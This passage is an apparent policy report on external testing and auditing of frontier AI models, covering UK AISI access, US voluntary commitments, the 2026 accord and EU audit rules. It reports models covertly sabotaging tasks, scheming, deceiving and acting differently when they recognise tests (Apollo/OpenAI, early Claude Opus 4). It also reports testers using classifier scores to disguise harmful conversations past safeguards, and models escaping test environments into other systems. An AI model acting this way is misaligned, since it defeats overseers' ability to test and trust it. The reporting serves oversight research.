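A model's written reasoning can also show that a good result is weaker than it looks. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. A tester who saw only the actions might have credited the training with the whole improvement. But the model's reasoning showed that it recognised tests more often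 after training, and further experiments found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when the model does not recognise a situation as a test.

Testers also need access to the right version of a model. In 2025 Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against using it even inside Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so often when this helped it reach a goal. Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought the model's efforts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) attributed the behaviour mainly to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, a problem the company said it had since corrected.

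This is a success for voluntary access, because an outsider gave the warning and the developer published it. But the evidence that the correction had worked came from Anthropic itself. When a tester reports a serious fault, a guideline could recommend that the developer give that tester the corrected version too. Repeating the tests the model failed would take far less time than a new assessment.

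### What AISI has gained from cooperation

AISI has tested frontier models by agreement with their developers since 2023. According to a written answer from April 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it had tested more than 30 models, and its work involved assessing safeguards and suggesting ways to improve them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its pre-release tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

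Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains what close cooperation can involve. The company gave AISI and its American counterpart versions of its models with and without safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the scores from its classifiers, which are the programs that decide whether to block a conversation. An ordinary user learns only whether a message got through, but a tester who can see the scores knows whether each change to a blocked message brought it closer to passing, and can find a weakness with fewer attempts.

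The testers found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards against the whole class of attack. This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody ran the same tests without the extra access for comparison. Still, testers could probably have obtained classifier scores or an unprotected model only from the developer.

In 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of what companies had agreed at the 2023 AI summit.

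The government has been reluctant to disclose which developers give AISI early access to their models. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models are being tested. This discretion may make developers more willing to take part, but it also protects any that refuse from public scrutiny.

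Access also gives AISI no say over what a developer does after testing. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and that Anthropic had released the product anyway. According to the peer, some of these methods could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. The exchange does not show how serious the weaknesses were at release, or whether Anthropic had fixed any of them. Unless the findings and the company's response are published, outsiders cannot tell whether the testing made the models safer.

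### The interruption in September and October 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Soon afterwards in Parliament, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about a Financial Times report on the missing test, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

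Early coverage treated the omission as Anthropic's decision. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* on 9 September that the company had declined to submit the model. Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

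The parties gave these accounts, most of them collected by Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*:

- The US administration. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first, to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received them. The official called this the policy for "every new frontier model" and gave as a reason that the developers were American. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.
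- Anthropic. The company declined to comment to Politico. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 had said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.
- OpenAI. The company declined to comment to Bloomberg.
- The British side. An official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, had acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

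The official described a standing policy, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier tests of Mythos and Fable unless American agencies had already finished testing those models. Reuters, in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), reported the request in the context of growing White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models. The reason for the request was therefore American security, and nobody publicly alleged that Anthropic was hiding a fault in Mythos 5.1.

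On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI new models before release without going against the White House, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither company nor the president's representatives immediately commented to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) added that the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

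Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of its reversal, so it measures how long the request was publicly known. News of the missing Mythos 5.1 test had appeared by 9 September, at least 32 days before the reported reversal. The White House did not publish the date of its request, so AISI may have lacked access to new models for even longer.

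The clearest effect on testing was that AISI did not examine Mythos 5.1 before its release. A later test could still lead to warnings for users and provide information to government, but it could not lead to fixes before the first customers began using the model. The reversal also allowed developers to share but did not require them to, so a developer that had found the interruption convenient could have chosen to continue it.

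The episode shows that information-sharing guidelines may not protect a voluntary arrangement from outside pressure. AISI had government backing, three years of working relationships and technical staff whom developers respected, but it lost access because a third party with more influence over the developers asked them to stop. A private auditor that relied on a guideline alone would be in a weaker position. A signed contract would at least give the auditor a claim against a client that withdrew.

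### What the Commons committee recommended

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these arrangements at a hearing on 13 October. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked them how they work with AISI. AISI and senior officials appeared last, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

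The committee's conclusions followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable but says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee three things: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. It lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. Several bear directly on what an outside tester can see or do:

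| Gap identified by the committee | Position under voluntary arrangements |
|---|---|
| No statutory powers for model access | AISI depends on the developer's agreement |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The developer decides which claims outsiders can check, and with what evidence |
| Too little control over internal use, training and containment | Tests before public release can come too late for a model already at work inside the company |
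| No proof of safety before release | A developer can release a model while a tester's questions remain open |
| No powers to restrict or halt deployment | AISI can report a danger but cannot stop the release |

The first two gaps need different remedies. A legal right to test a model would let AISI look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Verifying a developer's claims about, for example, how closely it monitors its internal agents may also require records and interviews with staff. A statute that covered only "access to models" could therefore leave the second gap open.

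Besides statutory access, the committee favours a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It argues that none of these measures would be enough alone, and wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. It thinks a government accountable to Parliament should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

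The Ada Lovelace Institute, a member of the consortium that will inform the UK guidelines, had asked for similar powers earlier in the year. In a July report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identified a harm. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but said the body's work was disconnected from regulatory action.

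Ministers have neither accepted nor ruled out such powers. Narayan told MPs in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He also pointed out that developers including Google DeepMind already gave AISI recent models before release, as reported in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The interruption two months later weakened that point. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

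Governments normally answer a select committee within two months, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* should arrive by mid-January 2027.

### Should access remain voluntary?

One of the best arguments for voluntary agreements is that they can be put in place faster than legislation. AISI began testing within months of its creation, while an Act of Parliament would have had to define a frontier model, decide when a developer must submit one and provide for appeals. Agreements are also easier to change. When models' written reasoning became useful evidence, OpenAI could give it to METR without waiting for a change in the law.

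Developers can also share more voluntarily than they would under legal compulsion. A developer that wants help with its safeguards has reason to offer a model without them, explain its design and point out the parts it worries about. If it expected AISI to use the information in enforcement, its lawyers might check every answer and release only what the statute required. This concern is reasonable, but legal powers don't rule out informal cooperation. Bank supervisors can legally demand information, and banks still discuss problems with them informally, partly because they know the supervisor could insist.

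Legal powers would do most for continuity of access. AISI could plan its work without depending on each company's willingness or release schedule. At present, a company that gives AISI three weeks to test a model may lose time to a rival that gives it none. Requiring all developers to provide the same access would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies the law could reach.

The choice depends partly on which models developers withhold. Suppose they release ten models in a year and one has a serious fault. Under voluntary access, AISI tests nine models and has a 60% chance of finding the fault if the faulty model is among them. Under compulsory access, it tests all ten, but developers are less helpful and the chance falls to 50%.

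| Chance that the withheld model is the faulty one | Chance of finding the fault with voluntary access | Chance with compulsory access |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as for any other model | 54% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |

In this invented example, voluntary access works better if refusals are unrelated to faults. Compulsory access works better once the withheld model has more than about a 17% chance of being the faulty one. We can't tell from the September interruption which case is closer to reality, because the stated reason for withholding models was American policy. A public record of who refused AISI, and why, would help show this, but the government does not publish one.

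A right of access would also not have addressed the peer's complaint about Fable 5 and Mythos, because AISI had access to both but no power to delay their release. The committee treats access and delay as separate powers, and Parliament could grant one without the other. A right of access is the more modest step because the developer still decides whether to release the model, although it may have to explain why it ignored a warning.

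A British law requiring developers to submit models before releasing them in Britain might have done little to help AISI in September. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the requirement would not have applied. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. According to Stan's article, the US government had also blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If British law had required Anthropic to submit a model during such a ban, the company would have had to break one country's law or stay out of the other's market.

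Parliament could keep voluntary cooperation as the normal route and give AISI the power to demand access when cooperation fails. The law would set a minimum level of access, such as a certain number of weeks with the version due for release and one version without safeguards, and developers could agree to offer more. They would probably negotiate more seriously if refusal led to a formal demand, and AISI could keep most of its relationships informal. The minimum would need regular review, or developers might come to treat it as all they had to provide.

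A power for AISI alone would give private testers no new rights. METR would still have to negotiate its time with each model, and the supermarket's auditor would still have no right to the software company's test results. Parliament could extend the right to approved assurance providers, but it would then have to decide who qualifies, who pays and what happens to an auditor that leaks a developer's secrets.

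## The White House's voluntary commitments

Since 2023, the White House has twice persuaded leading AI companies to promise publicly that outsiders will examine their work. Neither set of promises is legally binding, so both offer evidence on whether companies keep voluntary commitments. Researchers have scored the companies on the first set. The second dates from September 2026, and its first deadlines fall at the end of December.

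### What companies promised in 2023

In July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration obtained the first voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page text contained eight commitments, which the companies intended to follow until regulations on the same issues took effect.

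Two of the eight commitments directly concern outside scrutiny. The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and said they would draw on "independent domain experts" for major releases. They also promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

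The companies committed to sharing information with one another and with governments, but not with the independent experts. The commitments also did not specify what these experts could see, how long they would have, or whether they could publish. A company could therefore claim to have met its commitment by giving an expert an afternoon with a chatbot.

The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released, so it did not require a company to test a slightly weaker model. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best model.

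### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories against the text of the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, and the whole team settled disagreements. They relied only on what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and answered no if they found no adequate evidence.

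The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
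| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models, with inside and outside testers | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model parameters from theft and leaks | 23% |

The last figure depends on the score for Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir receives full marks for protecting parameters in the table but zero in the paper's text, and using the zero would lower the average to 17%. The top figure overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and received credit for a commitment they could not break. Across the 26 questions on the other seven commitments, the average falls to 47%.

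The results for information sharing vary widely. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety practices, because all belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Nine had published evidence of sharing safety information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to non-public sharing with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Forum membership was the easiest of these to check and required the least of companies. A guideline to "adopt a policy on auditor access" might achieve similarly high compliance without giving auditors access to any more files.

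Wang and colleagues found evidence of outside red-teaming at eight of the 16 companies. All 16 had described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five had published safety evaluations.

### Silence and vague wording

The scores measure published evidence, so a "no" can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to detail how they protect their parameters. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She also found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on red-teaming. This makes it less likely that all the low scores are due to companies not publishing what they did, although companies' replies to a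 journalist are also weak evidence.

The scores could also be too generous, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for what companies said about themselves. A high score also does not prove that the promises changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the companies that signed in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Without a comparison group of similar companies that never signed, nobody can tell how much of the red-teaming would have happened anyway.

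The wording made scoring difficult even when companies had published plenty of information. The two researchers worked from the same questions and documents but at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers. They agreed on 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if each had answered yes at random about 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason for the disagreements. The drafters of the British guidelines could run the same trial before publication by giving two people a draft expectation and one firm's records and checking whether they reach the same answer.

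Some promises were too broad to test this way. The companies promised to work on "protecting children", for instance, and Meta received credit for partnering with Thorn, a child protection organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Vague wording also let companies judge themselves leniently. Meta said it had kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond publication. The text of the commitments did not specify whether publication was enough.

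The White House also asked the same things of very different businesses. Several signatories hardly develop models, yet all promised to protect model parameters. A British guideline addressed simply to "firms" could repeat this mistake by asking a supermarket for training records that only its AI supplier holds.

### The 2026 accord and its four layers

President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Reports can seem to disagree about the signatories because Trump also signed, and because some later lists name SpaceX instead of xAI. Elon Musk runs both companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the same six companies and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

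Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, in some cases entering other organisations' systems. The accord responds with four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
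2. An internal team. It checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. This independent body assesses whether the controls are working.
4. A board committee. Independent directors hear from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company deals with the problems they report.

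The third layer differs from the red-teaming of 2023 because it depends on access inside the company. Red-teamers can learn something useful by attacking a finished model from outside, but an auditor judging whether an internal alarm led anyone to act needs alert logs, test records and conversations with staff, much as in the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose. The accord calls for this judgment, but Mascellino's account of its terms includes no promise of the necessary access.

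Five of the six companies also signed in 2023, so they have a track record. On information sharing, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100%, Google and Meta 75%, and Nvidia 25%. These differences suggest that companies agreeing to the same wording on auditing could give auditors very different levels of access.

### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise by hiring outside assessors, but get assessments of very different quality. One might hire the consultants who helped design its controls and have them spend two weeks reading its policies, while the other might give specialists with no other ties to the company three months with its alert logs and let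 them publish.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty because an evaluator, unlike an auditor, may report test results without saying whether they are good enough.

Under the accord, reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a public report. Directors might learn that a control had failed while customers and other companies did not. There may be good security reasons to delay publication until the company has fixed the fault, but they would not justify keeping the failure secret indefinitely.

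On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that executives had pressed for faster testing, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A board committee that received an outside auditor's report might have heard about such concerns in time, but only if the auditor had seen the internal warnings or spoken to the people who wrote them. An auditor who saw only the company's written procedures could have reported that everything was in order.

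### Deadlines since September

After the signing, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. It also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

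The accord itself gave no dates. At a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the six companies agreed to the following deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but not what powers it has |
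| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names a firm, but not what the firm may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap appears, and what it contains |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a board committee of independent directors to have met and checked compliance | Little, since a company can miss the date and still have aimed to meet it |

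The dates are an improvement. On 1 January 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will have missed a deadline it agreed to. However, the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Another problem is that the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor could start work without settled criteria. The auditor could help write the criteria, but it would then be judging the company against rules it had helped to draft. Desai raises a similar concern about assessors who designed the controls they review.

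The deadline for hiring also came only 28 days after the meeting. This may favour firms that already work for the companies and have signed their confidentiality agreements, because they could start quickly, though a new firm might find it easier to deliver bad news. METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows that a signatory can already arrange serious outside scrutiny, but it examined how much AI was speeding up research, not whether the accord's controls worked.

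### The case for a short voluntary text

The accord's brevity probably made it easier to sign, since a long annex on auditors' rights would have given the parties far more to disagree about. The main text takes up one page, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which describes an industry divided over safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, while Trump wants the companies to press ahead.

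The companies also presented the commitments as a first step. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called them "a start", and Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, as reported in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for later laws. Starting with a page of principles will have been sensible if those meetings produce clear terms for auditors.

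Congress was at an impasse and not close to passing an AI law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete. Wang and colleagues criticize the 2023 text but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and focus on aims other than reducing their legal risk.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that companies should police themselves, partly because outsiders struggle to examine such complex models. Complexity is an obstacle, but much of the difficulty comes from the limited access that companies give, and they could reduce that difficulty by sharing more.

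### The objections

Desai has a commercial interest in some of her proposals. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The minimum qualifications she wants would probably bring it business, and accreditation would favour firms that already have it. Other items on her list give Schellman no obvious advantage. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to state in their reports what they examined and left out. She also warns that assurance could become too expensive for small developers. Her central observation, that the accord does not define a qualified auditor, is correct regardless of her commercial interest.

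Others doubt that better voluntary standards would be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race that drives unsafe decisions. An auditor's warning is less likely to delay a release if the delay helps a competitor and the company does not pay for any harm the release causes.

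Microsoft, which signed in 2023 but not in 2026, wants a mix of both approaches. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own evaluations and assessment by qualified third parties. Under this plan, a voluntary standard for auditors would still be useful, but the public would not depend on it for protection against the greatest risks.

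There is also reason to be cautious about detailed rules, because a text that prescribed particular tests could soon require the wrong ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), written shortly before the accord, describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. Terms of access carry less of this risk, because companies can agree to show an auditor every alert from the past six months before anyone has settled how best to analyse them.

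### Rewriting one promise

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should also suit the company's role in the supply chain and let the public verify the result. Applied to the accord's third layer, this advice might produce the following invented text, which covers a single control, the monitoring of AI agents that work inside the company:

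> By 31 March 2027, the company will give its outside auditor read-only access to a list of every AI agent working inside the company, marking any its monitoring does not cover; the full log of monitoring alerts from the past six months, including those staff dismissed; and the reports from all tests of the monitoring. The auditor may run its own tests and interview the staff who handle alerts. The company will answer further requests within ten working days. If it refuses one, it will give a written reason and offer another form of access. Within 60 days of the end of the audit, it will publish the auditor's name, any other business the two have together, the auditor's conclusion in the auditor's own words, and a list of anything the auditor requested but did not receive.

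The rewritten promise gives outsiders definite answers to questions that the accord leaves open:

| Question | Accord, with the December deadlines | Rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| When must the auditor have access? | No date; the company only has to hire an auditor by 31 December | 31 March 2027 |
| Does the auditor see alerts that staff dismissed? | The company decides | Yes; if not, the gap appears in the published list |
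| Does the auditor have other business with the company? | The company need not say | The company publishes it |
| Has the company refused any request? | Perhaps only the board will know | The company publishes every refusal |

The consultants' two-week review of policies would no longer satisfy the promise, because they never received the alert log. Two researchers scoring the company from its published documents would also have much less to disagree about than Wang and colleagues' team had over "protecting children".

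Precision could also help under existing law, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company announced that its auditor had received the full log when the company had withheld half, the false statement would be fairly easy to identify. It would be much harder to disprove a claim that the company's controls had been "independently assessed".

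Even the longer version relies partly on the auditor. Only someone inside the company can tell whether the alert log is complete, and an auditor hoping for another contract might agree to leave an awkward refusal off the list. A company might also supply only the items in the paragraph, so the auditor needs the right to request more.

The greater drawback is length. This paragraph covers one control at one kind of company, and a full set for all four layers might run to many pages, which six rivals would have been unlikely to sign quickly. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the public text short and moving the detail to an appendix or supporting document. The British consortium could do the same, with a one-page statement for executives and a separate list for each type of audit. For the hiring tool, the statement would include "suppliers should cooperate with their customers' auditors",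 and the list would require the supplier to provide its log of every bias test within ten working days.

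## European rules that give auditors a right to information

The European Union already gives some auditors a legal right to information. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to their systems. Platforms have published two full rounds of audit reports and are now publishing a third. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives a narrower right to officially approved assessors. For the most advanced models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, which the law gives companies good reasons to sign.

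### Access under the Digital Services Act

The yearly audit applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, including Facebook, TikTok and AliExpress. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the rules for these services, added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Roblox and Reddit, as Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act*. A service's first audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor has up to a year from then to finish. If OpenAI received its notice in August, the period starts in December 2026 and the report is due by December 2027. The law will then require OpenAI to give an auditor access, but only to check its compliance with the DSA.

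Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to pay for the audit and give the auditor the cooperation it needs to work effectively and on time. Platforms must provide data and access to premises, and answer the auditor's questions. A platform that breaches its duties under the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which reads much like the list a guideline would need:

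- Before the audit begins, the platform sends a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, any analysis it has made of its risks, and explanations of the relevant algorithms.
- During the audit, it gives access "without undue delay" to all the data the auditor needs, including personal data, and to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises.
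- It supplies people to explain the systems and help run tests, and helps the auditor get information that its contractors hold.
- Both sides sign an agreement that names contact points, sets a timetable and says how they will settle disputes. The auditor attaches the agreement to its report.

The DSA's rule on contractors addresses a problem the supermarket's auditor faced when the hiring tool's records belonged to another company. A platform cannot excuse itself by saying that a supplier has the file. But the duty falls on the platform, so it still needs contracts that let it obtain the file.

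For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but could improve, or "negative" if it did not comply. The auditor needs a high, though not absolute, level of confidence in each conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

If the auditor lacks the evidence for a conclusion, it must explain why, much as a financial auditor reports a scope limitation, but the regulation does not require it to presume non-compliance. Under the regulation, an auditor that doubts what a platform has supplied should change its methods and look for better evidence, which may mean testing the system itself.

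### What the published audits found

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024 and the second a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it is partly assessing its own work.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
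| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Most services failed overall, even though auditors were satisfied on most points, because failing one obligation is enough to fail the audit. A service with 75 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would have a 99% chance of failing at least one. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform behaves. In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

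KPMG describes the fall in negative conclusions as steady improvement. Improvement may explain some of the fall, but four services were new in 2025, and the percentages leave out every obligation on which an auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor reaches no conclusion on an obligation that the previous auditor judged negatively, the negative rate falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

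Such gaps were common in 2025 at three services. Auditors could not conclude on between 17% and 20% of obligations at Zalando, Facebook and Instagram. Across all services, the gaps were concentrated in important duties:

| Duty | Services on which the auditor could not conclude, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Give researchers access to public data | 24% |
| Assess risks to society | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 17% |
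| Protect minors | 14% |

KPMG puts gaps caused by a lack of evidence in the same category as those caused by Commission investigations, so its figures do not show how often missing information was the cause. According to its commentary, ongoing investigations were the main reason at Facebook and Instagram, while Zalando's auditor cited insufficient evidence. In some cases, marketplaces' records were too incomplete for auditors to check whether the companies had warned customers about illegal products, a problem that a right of access cannot fix.

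*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the third round on 1 December 2026, when it was still incomplete. The consulting firm FTI again found that Pornhub had failed to protect minors. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument for the second year running. An auditor can therefore repeat an unwelcome finding about a paying client but can't make the client act on it.

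### An example: YouTube's recommendations

Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, carried out the audit. YouTube must explain in plain language the main factors that its recommender system uses to choose which videos to suggest. It must also assess and reduce the risks that the system creates, for instance to users' mental health.

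On the first duty, EY had the kind of access that testers of frontier models often lack. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender, then confirmed that its main factors matched those on YouTube's public information page. This is useful because an outsider cannot tell from the page alone whether it is accurate.

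On the second duty, EY looked at how YouTube had scored the probability and severity of each risk, but does not appear to have assessed the risks itself. Elsewhere in the report, EY said it gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not work consistently as intended. Holznagel objects that this is a reason to test them.

A direct test can be simple. In a hypothetical example, an auditor creates 200 accounts, half of which watch ten videos about loneliness and half ten about cooking. The auditor then counts how many of the next 200 suggestions to each account concern loneliness. If the loneliness group receives far more such suggestions, and their share grows as the accounts follow them, the auditor has evidence of a harmful spiral. The auditor could also ask the platform for its own experiments on the same effect and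 compare the results.

EY could not answer this question by reading the code. The code shows which signals the system uses, but the effect also depends on which videos are available and what people watch. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examined first-round audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, proposes this kind of test with simulated users.

In 2025, auditors reached no negative conclusions on the rules about explaining recommendations and offering a feed not based on profiling. In November 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding concerns TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks, because repeated suggestions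 may lead users through harmful sequences of videos about sadness or body image. TikTok can still contest the finding. The finding is consistent with the audits, because a platform can describe its feed accurately and still fail to address the harm it causes.

### When the regulator is already investigating

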